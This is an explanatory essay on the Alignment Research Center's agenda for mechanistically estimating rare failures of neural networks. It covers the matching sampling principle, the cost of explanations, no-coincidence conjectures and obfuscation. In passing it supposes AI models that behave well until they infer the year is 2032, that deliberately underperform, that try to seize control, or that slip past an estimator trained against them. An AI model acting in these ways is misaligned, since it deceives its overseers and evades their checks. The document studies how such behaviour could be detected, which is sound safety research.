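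2. avg[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − A(θ, c))²] ≤ ε² × avg[V(θ, c)], where "avg" means the average over s and c;
3. G is mechanistic.

The notation O(...) means "at most some constant multiple of". The limits on time and error come from sampling. Averaging N random outputs gives an expected squared error of V/N, so 1/ε² samples reduce this to ε²V. The estimator gets about as much time as those samples would take and must be at least as accurate.

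For ε = 0.01, the estimator may take about as long as 1/ε² = 10,000 runs of the network (forward passes), and its squared error may be at most 0.0001 of the variance. Suppose the output is 1 when the network fails and 0 when it succeeds, and the network fails 10% of the time on every question. The variance is then 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the squared error may be at most 0.000009. This makes the typical error at most 0.003, so the estimate is usually within about 0.3 percentage points of the true 10%.

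The same limit is very easy to meet when failures are rare. If the network fails once in a billion runs, the variance is about 10⁻⁹ and the permitted squared error is 10⁻¹³. An estimator that ignored the network and always answered "zero" would have a squared error of only 10⁻¹⁸. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) point out that once a probability falls below 1/N, N samples estimate it worse than a guess of zero does. The limit would rule out the estimator that always answers zero only if ε² were below 10⁻⁹, which would allow more than a billion forward passes.

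So an estimator could satisfy the principle and still need at least as much computation as sampling for the failures ARC cares about most. ARC also relies on the expectation that an estimator which matches sampling in every case will do substantially better where a network has a lot of structure, as in the vault and the three-condition detector. The formula does not imply this improvement, so a proof of the principle would not establish it.

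The order of the "for every" and "there is" clauses also means that ARC has to produce the estimator before anyone chooses a training algorithm, so a single estimator must work for every way of training a given architecture. The explaining algorithm, however, can depend on how the training works. It also receives the same random choices s, so it can follow the training run step by step and build up the explanation as gradient descent builds up structure in the weights.

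At one extreme, T might return random weights. E has no time for any interesting work, so the explanation can be empty. At the other extreme, T and E have unlimited time, so T can choose the weights that are hardest to explain and E can choose the most helpful explanation. This case is the basic form of the principle. ARC conjectures that for any limit on T's time or memory, an E with the same limit can produce a suitable explanation.

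If the principle is true, it also applies to more sophisticated sampling methods, such as importance sampling, which oversamples inputs likely to cause a rare event and then corrects for the oversampling. Any unbiased sampling method is a program that turns random bits into an estimate, so we can treat the method as the network M and its random bits as x. M's average output is then the quantity we want, and its variance is the method's expected squared error. With ε = 1, the principle implies that a mechanistic estimate can be at least as accurate in about the time the method takes to run once. ARC considers this argument almost, but not perfectly, tight.

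In its broad form, the conjecture, which Wu and colleagues call bold, is that a mechanistic procedure can match or exceed any estimation procedure if it has the record of the training or other process that selected the parameters. This would mean, for example, that one could estimate how often one chess network beats another by reasoning from the rules of chess and the strengths and weaknesses of each network's strategies, without having them play.

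### Why the explanation must answer random questions

ARC's first attempt at the principle did not include c. It required a short explanation from which the estimator could compute one number, the network's average output. But the explanation could simply contain that number, and the estimator could output it without using any other information about the network.

Adding a random question closes this loophole. For a language model, c might determine the opening of a document and x the rest, and the estimator would have to estimate how often the model fails on documents with that opening. If c is 100 bits long, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible questions. An explanation with a trillion parameters could list only a tiny fraction of the answers, so it has to contain information about the network that lets the estimator work out the rest.

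The explanation must also be short, with

|π| ≤ O(|θ|),

where |π| is the length of the explanation and |θ| is the number of parameters in the network. ARC's main reason is practical. It wants to train the explanation in parallel with the network, so an update to the explanation should take about as long as an update to the weights. It also argues that an explanation of this length should be enough. If an object contained far more independent structure than its own size, that would be an "outrageous coincidence".

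However, the estimator only has to be accurate on average over the questions. ARC cannot demand accuracy on all of them, because a network could treat c as a computer program and run it on x. The explanation cannot depend on c, so the estimator would need to predict the behavior of any program without advice about that program.

A limit on the average error still allows some large errors. In the example with a 10% failure rate, being completely wrong about one question in a million would add at most 0.000001 to the average squared error, so an estimator could do this and still meet the limit of 0.000009. A smaller ε would tighten the limit but require more computation. If a model behaves dangerously only under one very unusual condition, and c picks out that condition, the guarantee for ordinary questions may do little to limit the estimator's error there.

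### What "mechanistic" rules out

Ordinary sampling satisfies the conditions on time and error without any explanation, so the principle would be trivially true if the estimator did not have to be mechanistic. Most of the principle's content therefore comes from that requirement.

ARC explains the word with an estimator whose explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0 and gives no further information. The network takes n-bit inputs, of which there are 2ⁿ. The estimator runs 100 of them and gets the output 1 every time. Sampling would conclude that the average is 1. A mechanistic estimator must return

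100/2ⁿ.

The estimator counts 1 for each of the 100 known inputs and keeps its default guess of 0 for all the others. For n = 100, its estimate is about 8 × 10⁻²⁹, which is almost as wrong as possible if the network always outputs 1. ARC believes that a short explanation of the constant output would exist in that case, but the estimator may not return 1 until it has that explanation.

Hilton describes the difference between mechanistic estimation and sampling as one between deductive and inductive reasoning. Someone who samples sees a large output and assumes, without identifying the cause, that the same cause applies to other inputs. A mechanistic estimator may generalize from one input to another only if it can identify the cause. This strictness makes sense for a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. A hundred good answers now show that something causes the model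 to behave well, but not whether that cause will still apply in 2032.

In its 2026 overview, ARC extends the rule to every object an estimator might examine. The estimator may not treat two neurons as varying together because they did so on 100 inputs, even if those inputs came from a mechanical calculation of what an earlier layer does. It also may not build a complicated new object from the model and then sample that. Otherwise the estimator could avoid relying on the model's visible behavior but still rely on the behavior of its parts.

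The overview's example comes from number theory. Let λ(i) be +1 if the number i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate the average of λ(i) for i up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Suppose we pick 1,000 numbers at random and their values add up to 40. Sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator presumes that +1 and −1 are equally common and that knowing the value for one number doesn't help predict the value for another. It therefore still expects the remaining values to average 0, and its estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

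In this case the presumption is a good one, and the 0.04 is mostly noise. For another function, the presumption might be badly wrong. ARC claims that there would then be an argument showing why, and that the estimator could take this argument as advice. The example also shows that the rule allows an estimator to choose at random what to examine closely, as long as it doesn't assume that the rest looks the same. ARC's 2025 post offered "no random sampling" only as a rough test of whether a method is mechanistic.

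The overview describes the aim as breaking a frightening object into pieces that cannot work together to deceive us. A deception would require several neurons to interact, so examining neurons one at a time would not rule it out. Each piece therefore has to be both simple and independent of the others. Many of ARC's algorithms build an estimate from terms that, as far as anyone can tell, are uncorrelated.

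ARC still has no formal definition of "mechanistic", though Hilton said in his talk that its researchers can confidently classify most methods. This gap matters because the condition is a major one. Outsiders can measure an estimator's time and error, but if a new method passes on both, they have to rely on ARC to judge whether it is mechanistic.

### The cost of explaining

The limit on Time(E) would make the proposal practical. If the constant hidden in the O is 1, finding the explanation takes as long as finding the weights, so the total computation doubles. A training run that occupies a data center for three months would take six, or need a second data center. ARC calls this an "alignment tax" of 100%, meaning the extra resources needed to make a system safe, and considers it small compared with the harm of a catastrophe.

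But the notation permits any constant factor. An explaining algorithm a hundred times slower than training would satisfy the formula, though probably no company would pay for it. The formula excludes algorithms whose computation grows faster than that of training. If explaining took computation proportional to the square of that used in training, a training run 1,000 times larger would take a million times more computation to explain. Christiano says in the discussion of *Returning to ARC* that ARC is prepared to give up on a method if it does not scale as well as training.

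The limit covers only finding the explanation. Each estimate then takes additional computation, up to the equivalent of 10,000 forward passes for ε = 0.01. Developers who trained a model against the estimates would need a great many of them.

The explaining algorithm also has to run from the start of training. David Matolcsi, a theoretical researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, considers a company that only keeps refining a base model it trained earlier. ARC would have missed most of the training, and Matolcsi thinks it might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

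### The 2026 account

Christiano reports that ARC has replaced its single estimator, G(X | π), with a family of estimators,

G_m(X | π),

where X is the quantity to estimate and m is a computing budget. A larger m allows the estimator to work out finer detail. If X comes from a random network, π can be empty. If X comes from a trained network, π has to explain the structure that training put there. For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for a single explanation of roughly a trillion parameters that helps to answer typical questions about it.

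The 2025 statement had already moved in this direction by including a tolerance ε and random questions. The 2022 plan differed more, because it sought explanations of particular behaviors and so raised the problem of capacity allocation, or which behaviors deserve the effort. The explanation is now supposed to describe everything the network has learned, leaving the many unstructured details, such as the circuit's 1,024 outputs, for the estimator to work through as m grows.

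A very specific question might still need extra advice. Christiano's rule of thumb is that a question that takes n bits to specify may need about n bits of advice on top of the main explanation. Specifying one question in a million takes about 20 bits, which is negligible next to a trillion parameters. But finding the right 20 bits of advice by trying every combination would take about a million attempts.

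In ARC's overview, the explanation is part of a longer process for aligning a powerful model:

1. Monitor the training and detect structure as it enters the weights.
2. Convert the structure into advice for the estimator.
3. Give the estimator a description of the inputs the model will receive.
4. Estimate a quantity that matters for safety, such as the probability of a catastrophic failure.
5. Optimize the model to lower that estimate.

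For monitoring, ARC hopes that whenever the model learns something, the same knowledge goes into the advice. If a model's harmful plan relied on a chemical fact unknown to people, the estimate of harm would then take that fact into account. It is much less clear how to write such knowledge down. The overview considers AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. In principle, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed describe the finished network completely, but recovering the network from them means repeating the training. The advice might therefore be a series of programs, each longer but faster to run than the last. The overview calls ARC's thinking on this part half-baked, because ARC does not yet fully understand a single nontrivial example. It says that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

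ARC accepts ordinary sampling for describing the inputs, since no analysis of a model can reveal how often people will ask it for help with homework. Unlike the model, the outside world has not been optimized by gradient descent to look good to people, and possibly to fool them. Learning about the inputs first and reasoning from there can also give a more accurate estimate from the same data. Suppose that x follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, which is in fact 1, and that we want the average of x². Squaring N samples and averaging them gives an expected squared error of 6/N. Using the same samples to estimate the mean, then calculating the average of x² as the mean squared plus 1, gives about 4/N. ARC has spent very little time on realistic versions of this problem.

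The fourth step produces a number, not a diagnosis. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes a chess program that deliberately plays badly in certain positions. The estimator would give a lower probability of winning in those positions, because the explanation has to include whatever makes trying lead to victory, but it would never report that the program is not trying. Developers could similarly estimate the probability that an incident would look terrible if they investigated it, and that probability should jump when a model attempts to seize control. This would not catch a model that could also fool the investigation. Developers also need a mathematically defined score for good and bad outcomes, which the overview calls the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

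For the last step, Wu and colleagues propose "mechanistic training", which applies gradient descent to the estimate of the loss instead of the loss on sampled examples. Ordinary training on a million sampled examples has only about a 0.1% chance of including a one-in-a-billion event. Their current method has good guarantees only for networks with random weights, so it would not work well for a whole training run. To extend it, they suggest treating the weights as a structured part, which training selected, plus a random part.

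If the estimator sometimes underestimates the danger, training against its estimates will also tend to favor the models for which it does so. In its overview, ARC therefore asks for an estimator that is robust against adversaries. The train-and-explain version partly meets this requirement, because the estimator has to work for every training algorithm, including one designed to lower the estimates. But the explaining algorithm would also have to follow this extra training, and the guarantee would still be an average over training runs.

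### The odds of success

Christiano and Matolcsi have both put numbers on ARC's chances, but the numbers refer to different things.

| Source of the figure | Probability | What it is a probability of |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2026 | "less than 50-50" | Explaining an interesting computational phenomenon is not much harder than finding it |
| Christiano, 2026 | About 10% | ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete |
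| ARC staff, as Matolcsi understood them | Usually 10–20% | ARC's ambitious plans succeed |
| Matolcsi himself | About 0% | The ambitious agenda works |

Christiano's two figures are compatible because the 10% is for a much more demanding outcome. He takes ARC's most ambitious goals to be finding explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, with methods that also work for models trained on real-world data and give estimates good enough to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. ARC has to do all of this before the deadline, so it could run out of time even if it is right that explanations are about as easy to find as models.

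The 10% is also separate from Christiano's estimate of how much ARC will reduce the danger from AI. He puts the chance that existing alignment and control methods fail before broadly superhuman AI at 20–30%, and regards ARC's approach as a backup for that case. Counting smaller benefits as well, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would lower the risk by a couple of percent of its present level, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

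Matolcsi left ARC because he had become very skeptical of its agenda. He concedes that a figure of about 0% might sound overconfident. He says that with stakes this high, even a small probability of success would have obliged him to keep working there, so he decided to trust his own assessment of the obstacles. He still sees a decent chance that the research will produce a useful empirical technique along the way.

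Matolcsi left before ARC adopted the matching sampling principle, so neither of his figures accounts for the later changes. Christiano says ARC's answers to many of Matolcsi's objections are now clearer and easier to prove wrong, though he grants that they make the agenda look more ambitious. None of these numbers comes from a systematic forecast, and people who choose to work at ARC are likely to be more hopeful about it than people who leave.

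ARC and Matolcsi both look to small networks for evidence. ARC would count a good estimate for the larger AlgZoo networks as a breakthrough. Matolcsi has said that he would be extremely impressed by a method that could explain several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks, and that it would give him hope for more realistic cases. Christiano thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months.

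## The argument that an explanation is no harder to find than the model

The train-and-explain version of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) principle gives the explaining algorithm about as much time as training took. The original argument that this could be enough comes from ARC's 2022 post on explaining model behaviors. Christiano compares how many possibilities a search must try to find a model with how many it must try to find an explanation. He makes the comparison for exhaustive search and local search, and hopes it also holds for gradient descent, the method developers use.

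### Counting the tries

An exhaustive search tries every possible setting of a model's parameters. If the parameters take 30 bits to write down, there are 2³⁰ possible models, or about a billion. If the explanation also takes at most 30 bits, there are at most about a billion candidate explanations, so trying them all takes no more tries than trying all the models. This comparison depends only on the length of the explanation. No computer could find a large network by exhaustive search, but a similar comparison applies to more practical searches.

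A local search starts with a poor model, changes it slightly at random and keeps any change that lowers the loss. Suppose one random change in 2²⁰, or about a million, makes a particular 20-bit improvement. The search then needs about a million tries on average to find it. The explanation must then change to cover the improved model. If that change also takes 20 bits to specify, finding it at random takes about a million tries as well. A thousand steps of this size take about a billion tries for the model and another billion for the explanation. Finding all 20,000 bits at once by exhaustive search would take 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ tries, a number with more than 6,000 digits.

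Christiano's argument requires the change in the explanation to be no larger than the change in the model at every step. Because small steps save so much work, an explanation that ends up as short as the model can still be much harder to find. Suppose a model improves in ten steps of 20 bits each. Its explanation also reaches 200 bits, but it grows by only 10 bits in each of the first nine steps and by 110 in the last. Finding that last step would take about 2¹¹⁰, or 10³³, tries, while each step of the model took about a million.

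Gradient descent adjusts all the parameters together instead of trying random changes, so there are no tries to count. Christiano says only that this case is more complicated to analyze, and that he finds it very plausible that the argument works for gradient descent if it works for local search. So he has only an analogy for gradient descent, the method that matters most. Gradient descent finds models far faster than random changes would, and it might speed up the search for explanations just as much.

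### What the count leaves out

Testing a change to a model means running it on some examples, but testing a change to an explanation means calculating how well the new version accounts for the model, which could take much longer. If each test takes one run of the network for the model and 1,000 runs for the explanation, a million tests will take a million runs for the model and a billion for the explanation. ARC's formula allows a fixed ratio like this, but not one that grows with the size of the network. Christiano assumes a formal definition of "explanation" that comes with a quick way to score candidates, and ARC is still looking for such a definition.

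A small change to the model could also require a completely new explanation. A program that looks for primes x and x + 1 finds only 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Replacing the 1 with a 2 changes only one symbol, but the old explanation no longer applies. The new one has to account for how divisibility by 3, 5, 7 and so on affects the two numbers jointly. If a training step changed a network this way, the search would have to find all the bits of the new explanation at once.

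The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) post on sampling gives a partial answer to this argument. Suppose the training algorithm tries many random settings of the weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. No structure in the network explains the high average, but the explaining algorithm has followed the selection, so it can record in the explanation that these weights are unusual. The estimator must accept that statement unchecked. ARC considered requiring advice that the estimator can verify, but this would multiply the estimator's running time by the number of parameters in the network, which would be infeasible for a network with a trillion parameters.

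Copying what training found takes almost no work, so improvements that have no deeper cause don't undermine the counting argument. However, copying preserves only what training measured, such as a lower average loss. The explanation also has to support estimates for randomly chosen questions, and training will have measured the answers to very few of them.

Finally, a search may get no signal that it is making progress. In the circuit that outputs TRUE 256 times, the 15-bit pattern of NOT gates barely improves the score, but the 7-bit pattern of AND and OR gates is of little use without it. Finding both takes at most 2¹⁵ + 2⁷ = 32,896 tries if the search gets a signal when it finds the first pattern, but may take 2²², or about 4.2 million, if it gets one only when both are in place. With patterns ten times as long, a search that had to find both at once could need 2²²⁰ tries, which is too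 many to ever complete.

Gradient descent has the same weakness, because it follows the slope of the score and can't make progress when the score is flat. ARC can answer that the model's own training must have had a slope to follow, and that the explanation might improve when the model does. Experiments are needed to determine whether networks build up their structure gradually enough for this.

### A counterexample from the Game of Life

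Christiano himself points out that explanations are not always shorter than models. His counterexample is the Game of Life, which is played on an infinite grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. These rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down. But some regularities on the grid may be due to one particular pattern of 250 cells, which can take 250 bits to specify. Other regularities may depend on even larger patterns, so an explanation can be longer than the rules by any amount.

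The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* uses the glider as an example. A glider is an arrangement of five live cells that reappears every four steps, shifted by one cell diagonally. In the example, scientists can observe only two cells, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each is alive on 0.1% of steps. If the two were independent, A would be alive, and B alive 100 steps later, on 0.0001% of steps, but the scientists observe this on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often. They train a model that reproduces the observations. Internally, the model makes 10% of the cells on a large grid alive at random and simulates the next 1,000 steps.

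An estimator without an explanation would treat the cells as independent. It would calculate that 5% of them are alive after one step and about 0.75% after two, and it would find no connection between A and B. The explanation adds that a glider is present at a given starting cell with a probability of about 0.004%, that it will probably meet nothing on its way, and that it takes 100 steps to get from A to B. This raises the estimate to about 0.004% of steps, which is 40 times the figure for independent cells but less than half the true figure, partly because the calculation leaves out gliders that form later.

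How hard would it be for a search to find the glider? To keep the numbers simple, let each cell start alive with probability 1/2. We can write a glider as a 5-by-5 box with five live cells and 20 dead ones, including a border of dead cells around it. All 25 cells have to be right, so a box in a given position contains this glider with probability

2⁻²⁵ ≈ 1/33,600,000.

A grid about 5,800 cells on each side has roughly 33.6 million positions for the box, so it contains one such glider on average. Simulating this grid for 1,000 steps takes about 34 billion cell updates.

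Suppose a program fills single boxes at random and simulates each for four steps to see whether the pattern reappears one cell away. It too needs about 33.6 million tries on average. Nothing on the grid spreads faster than one cell per step, so each try involves at most 13 by 13 cells and takes at most 169 × 4 = 676 updates. The whole search takes about 23 billion updates, somewhat less than running the model once. Counting the glider's other phases and orientations would make it turn up sooner in both the grid and the search.

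Christiano repairs the argument with a conjecture that compares the computation needed to find an explanation with the computation needed to find the model *and run it*. He includes running the model because gliders can produce a noticeable regularity only if the grid is large enough for them to arise often by chance. A search that uses as much computation on random patterns as the model does will therefore find them too.

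The glider is an easy case, however. Its 25 bits are far fewer than the 200 bits of the rules, so it doesn't break the original assumption about length. A particular 250-cell pattern would occupy a given position with probability 2⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻⁷⁵, and no computer could simulate a grid large enough for one to be likely to appear by chance. Such a pattern could matter only if the rules tended to build it out of something simpler. A search would then have to simulate the simpler beginnings for long enough for the pattern to form, and identify it among the debris as the cause of the regularity. We knew what to test for in the glider search, but with an unfamiliar mechanism the program would first have to find a suitable test.

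The repair also covers only mechanisms that are reasonably common. In a hypothetical example from ARC's post, an acorn, a small pattern that grows for thousands of steps, occasionally sets off both sensors, with a probability of 0.000001%, 4,000 times lower than the glider's. A search that uses about as much compute as one run of the model would probably miss the acorn. Missing it would hardly affect an estimate of how often the sensors fire together. But ARC mainly wants to estimate rare failures, and if a failure depends on one rare mechanism, such a search has little advantage over sampling. It helps much more when a rare event combines several more common parts, as in the three-condition detector.

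Much of the important structure in a neural network comes from training, not random initialization, so the original comparison of lengths is more useful here. If someone had placed a 250-cell machine on the grid by hand, a complete description of the model would have to include those cells, and the explanation could copy them. The hardest cases are probably mixtures, in which training selects a short seed and the network's computation turns it into something complicated. Christiano's conjecture is meant to cover these too, since it counts the computation needed to run the model, but the glider example doesn't test the conjecture on such mixtures.

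### The no-coincidence principle

So far, the argument has assumed that there is an explanation to find. ARC's reason for believing that there is one comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (2023), Gowers considers why mathematicians are confident that the digits of π are evenly distributed, when they can't even prove that the digits don't eventually become all 0s and 1s. He argues that a bias would need a reason, and that almost any reason he can imagine would produce a visible bias within the first million digits. Mathematicians had calculated 62.8 trillion digits without finding a bias. From cases like this he draws the no-coincidence principle: if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it.

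Twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2, illustrate the principle. If we treat primes as random, apart from known facts about divisibility, we should expect about 440,368 twin pairs below 100 million. The true number is 440,312. On the same assumption, there should be infinitely many pairs. When Gowers wrote, nobody had proved this, but if there were a last pair, the primes after it would have to stop behaving randomly in exactly the way needed to prevent any more. By the no-coincidence principle there would be a reason for this, and nobody has thought of a plausible one. A "reason" in this sense can be a heuristic argument rather than a proof.

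Gowers applies the principle only to sufficiently "natural" statements, roughly those with few arbitrary constants. A statement about a particular trained network contains billions of them. ARC would like to replace this judgment of taste with a count of bits, as one of its researchers explains in the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*. Ten bits can pick out one of 1,024 cases. If a property holds by chance in 1% of cases, about ten of the 1,024 will have it, and no further explanation is needed for any of them. A coincidence calls for an explanation only when its probability is much lower than one in the number of cases the bits can distinguish, which here is 1 in 1,024.

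This makes the principle weaker for neural networks than it first appears. Training selects the weights, and that much selection may be enough to account for some of a network's good performance. The principle implies a further reason only for the performance that selection doesn't account for.

### A precise version for circuits

An informal principle is hard to argue for or against, so the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* states a formal version for reversible circuits. These circuits have as many output bits as input bits and never turn two different inputs into the same output. For a circuit with 3n bits, the "coincidence" is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

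There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each of them produces an output ending in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The probability that none of them does is about

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 20, about a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros, and we would expect about a million of them to produce outputs that also end in 20 zeros. The probability that none do is e^(−1,048,576), or about 2^(−1.5 million). ARC suggests building random circuits from n² layers of n small gates, or 8,000 gates for n = 20. About 230,000 bits are enough to specify all the gates and their wiring, so there are at most about 2^230,000 such circuits, and we wouldn't expect even one to have this property by luck. But some circuits have it for a clear reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the 20 final zeros into 20 final ones.

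ARC conjectures that every circuit with the property has a reason that a program can check. More exactly, there is a verifier that takes a circuit and a piece of advice, runs in polynomial time (at most some fixed power of the circuit's size), and either accepts or rejects. It satisfies two conditions:

- For every circuit with the property, some advice of polynomial length makes the verifier accept.
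- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which implies, roughly, that whenever a puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. ARC shares the general view that NP = coNP is false. Requiring only 99% makes the verifier's task easier, because it can accept a circuit that has the right sort of structure but lacks the property. For example, suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n. Whether its output ends in n zeros depends only on those 2n bits. They have 2ⁿ settings that end in n zeros, and on average one of these produces an output that also ends in n zeros. The chance that none does is about 1/e, or 37%, and in that case the circuit has the property. The verifier may accept every circuit built this way, even though most of them lack the property, because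 random circuits almost never have this structure.

ARC took several attempts to choose the property. It first considered circuits that output 1 for every input, but a verifier could recognize them without an explanation by running a few random inputs. It also tried a version about graphs with far more triangles than chance would produce. That version was true, but for an uninteresting reason. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to other polygons and to a quantity called the permanent, and ARC concluded that these settings were too simple to be a real test.

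The evidence on reversible circuits is thin. ARC's researchers looked at small circuits with the property and found very obvious structure in each, but they can't say whether this holds for larger circuits. One of them reports that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. ARC also suspects that, if the conjecture is true, nobody can prove it from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out that some circuit has the property by luck. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that, given a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies an arbitrarily stronger version of itself. ARC says it might lose faith in explaining neural networks and change direction if the conjecture were refuted.

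Some commenters expect the conjecture to fail. One cites Kurt Gödel's theorem that some short true statements have only astronomically long proofs, and the physicist Stephen Wolfram's view that many facts about simple programs have no explanation shorter than running them. ARC replies that a heuristic reason can be short even when every proof is long, as with twin primes. The commenter answers that any fixed system of heuristic arguments will have its own blind spots. This is a fair objection to a principle about all of mathematics, but it is weaker against the claim about circuits, because the commenter doesn't show that such blind spots produce coincidences as extreme as e^(−2ⁿ).

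### Whether a search could find it

A proof of ARC's conjecture would show that the advice exists, but not how to find it. Some cryptographers hope to exploit this gap. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues explore ways to hide how a circuit works by putting it in reversible form and making random local changes to it. The conjecture also allows the advice to be very long, since it requires only polynomial length. An explanation as long as the square of a network's size would qualify, which for a network with a trillion parameters means 10²⁴ numbers. ARC believes that a length nearly proportional to the circuit's size is probably enough, but the conjecture doesn't require this.

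One of Gowers's examples shows how far apart finding a phenomenon and explaining it can be. The number e^(π√163) is

262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925...,

which differs from a whole number by less than a trillionth. Someone who calculated e^(π√k) for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on would come across it by the 163rd try. The reason is that the number equals 640,320³ + 744 plus a series of extremely small terms, but deriving this series takes advanced number theory. On Christiano's count, 163 tries are worth only about 7 bits, and nobody could write down the necessary theory in 7 bits.

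ARC could reply that the theory has to be developed only once. A mathematician who already knows it can explain the near miss in a few lines and use the same theory for many other facts. In ARC's proposal, the estimator would supply this shared background, and each explanation would contain only what is particular to one network. The counting argument therefore depends on ARC building the general mathematics needed to understand networks into the estimator in advance. Otherwise the search has to discover that mathematics too, and training may provide no comparable budget for it.

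ARC's post on sampling sketches how the existence of an explanation could lead to a method for finding it. If a network has structure that would mislead an estimator, ARC hopes that a much shorter program can exploit this structure to rebuild the network quickly. The estimator could use the shortest such program as its explanation and treat what remains as random. The problem then reduces to handling networks that can't be compressed and finding the compression while the network trains. ARC says it is unclear whether a process running alongside training would have enough time to find the compression, but considers the idea worth exploring.

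Christiano also argues that alignment may have a deeper problem if explanations are too hard to find. An AI system that predicts the results of its actions must be able to distinguish actions that keep people safe from actions that only make the cameras show safe people. If no efficient method could do this, even perfect examples of both kinds would not be enough to train a system to do it. He suspects that whether explanations can be found and whether such a method exists have similar answers, although in 2022 he had neither a strong argument nor a convincing counterexample for either.

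Christiano uses a simple test for primes as a practice case. An odd number n passes the test if 2ⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. Every odd prime passes, and so do a few other numbers, such as 341 = 11 × 31. Most numbers that pass do so because they are prime. Mathematicians have found efficient ways to weed out the exceptions, but Christiano wants to know whether a program could derive such a method mechanically from the original test. If it could, that would suggest that telling apart the reasons for a behavior need not depend on human ingenuity.

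### The record of mathematics

Christiano's most direct evidence that explanations can be found is historical. He says in *Returning to ARC* that people have eventually explained essentially every surprising result of a computation. His hypothetical example is a search algorithm that solves 99% of problems when a simple analysis suggests 1%. Mathematicians both found and explained such results by hand, so he hopes that gradient descent can explain what gradient descent finds.

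This record is impressive, but mathematicians chose what went into it. They tend to work on questions that seem to have good answers, and they publish when they succeed. A strange numerical pattern that nobody can explain is more likely to be forgotten than to become a famous problem. Nobody selects a trained network because its behavior looks possible to explain, so the success rate for networks could be much lower.

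Zeilberger (2008) reads the record differently from Christiano. In *Opinion 90*, he compares believing that every coincidence has a reason to having a religious faith. He thinks many striking results are true "just because". His examples include the fact that four colors are enough for any map, and a simple formula that Ira Gessel conjectured for the number of certain walks on a grid. Leading experts tried and failed to prove the formula. Zeilberger, Manuel Kauers and Christoph Koutschan then proved it with a long computer calculation that gave no hint of why the answer was simple. Zeilberger offered $100 for a short proof without a computer and hoped that nobody would ever claim the money.

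Some of his examples are weak. He mentions that the digits 1828 occur twice in a row near the start of e = 2.718281828..., but a repeat of four digits has a 1 in 10,000 chance, and people might have noticed a similar pattern in many other places. Gessel's formula is a better example, but Alin Bostan, Irina Kurkova and Kilian Raschel later proved it without a computer, using functions from complex analysis. This supports Christiano's view that explanations tend to turn up in the end. It also shows that people can know a fact for years, and even have a proof of it, before they can explain why it is true.

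The Hadamard conjecture is a difficult case for ARC's own principle. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions, and the conjecture is that one exists for every size that is a multiple of 4. A table with 100 rows has 4,950 pairs of rows, and a random pair agrees in exactly half its positions only about 8% of the time. If we presume that the pairs are independent, the expected number of Hadamard matrices among the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible tables is below 10⁻²⁴⁰⁰. Yet mathematicians know algebraic ways to build them at this size and many others. ARC's researchers looked for a simple argument that covers every multiple of 4 and found none, even though mathematicians overwhelmingly expected the conjecture to be true. To keep their principle, they had to suppose that the conjecture was false or that everyone had missed the reason it was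 true.

*Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) argues that mathematicians' confidence that good reasons are there to find looks unreasonable, given what complexity theory has established about deduction and constructing proofs. If so, their past success may depend on something special about the problems they choose, and we would need to know whether trained networks share it. Gowers gives one reason for optimism, which is that bigger coincidences seem easier to explain, at least on average. A network that performs vastly better than chance would then be a better candidate for explanation than a slight bias in the digits of π.

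History provides the least evidence about how much work explaining takes, which ARC's proposal depends on. People suggested in 1852 that four colors are enough for any map, and the first accepted proof came in 1976, after a computer had checked well over a thousand cases. Delays like this don't refute Christiano, because ARC's formula allows explaining something to take many times as much work as finding it, as long as the ratio doesn't grow. To check whether it grows, we would need to know how much work both took for many phenomena of different sizes. Christiano cites no such figures, and the networks he wants to explain took far more computation to find than anything mathematicians discovered by hand.

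## What cryptography and complexity theory say about finding structure in finished weights

ARC's counting argument lets the search for an explanation follow the network through training from its random starting weights, whereas a post-hoc search has only the finished weights. Cryptography gives strong reasons to think a post-hoc search must sometimes fail, even when a short explanation exists.

### Programs that conceal how they work

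An obfuscator rewrites a program so that its code is hard to understand but its behavior stays the same. Ideally, reading the new code would reveal nothing that people couldn't learn by running it on inputs of their choice. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program, so cryptographers work with a weaker standard called *indistinguishability obfuscation*, or iO. If two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient observer can tell which one an iO obfuscator has rewritten. In 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed an iO obfuscator whose security follows from well-studied assumptions about which problems are hard for computers.

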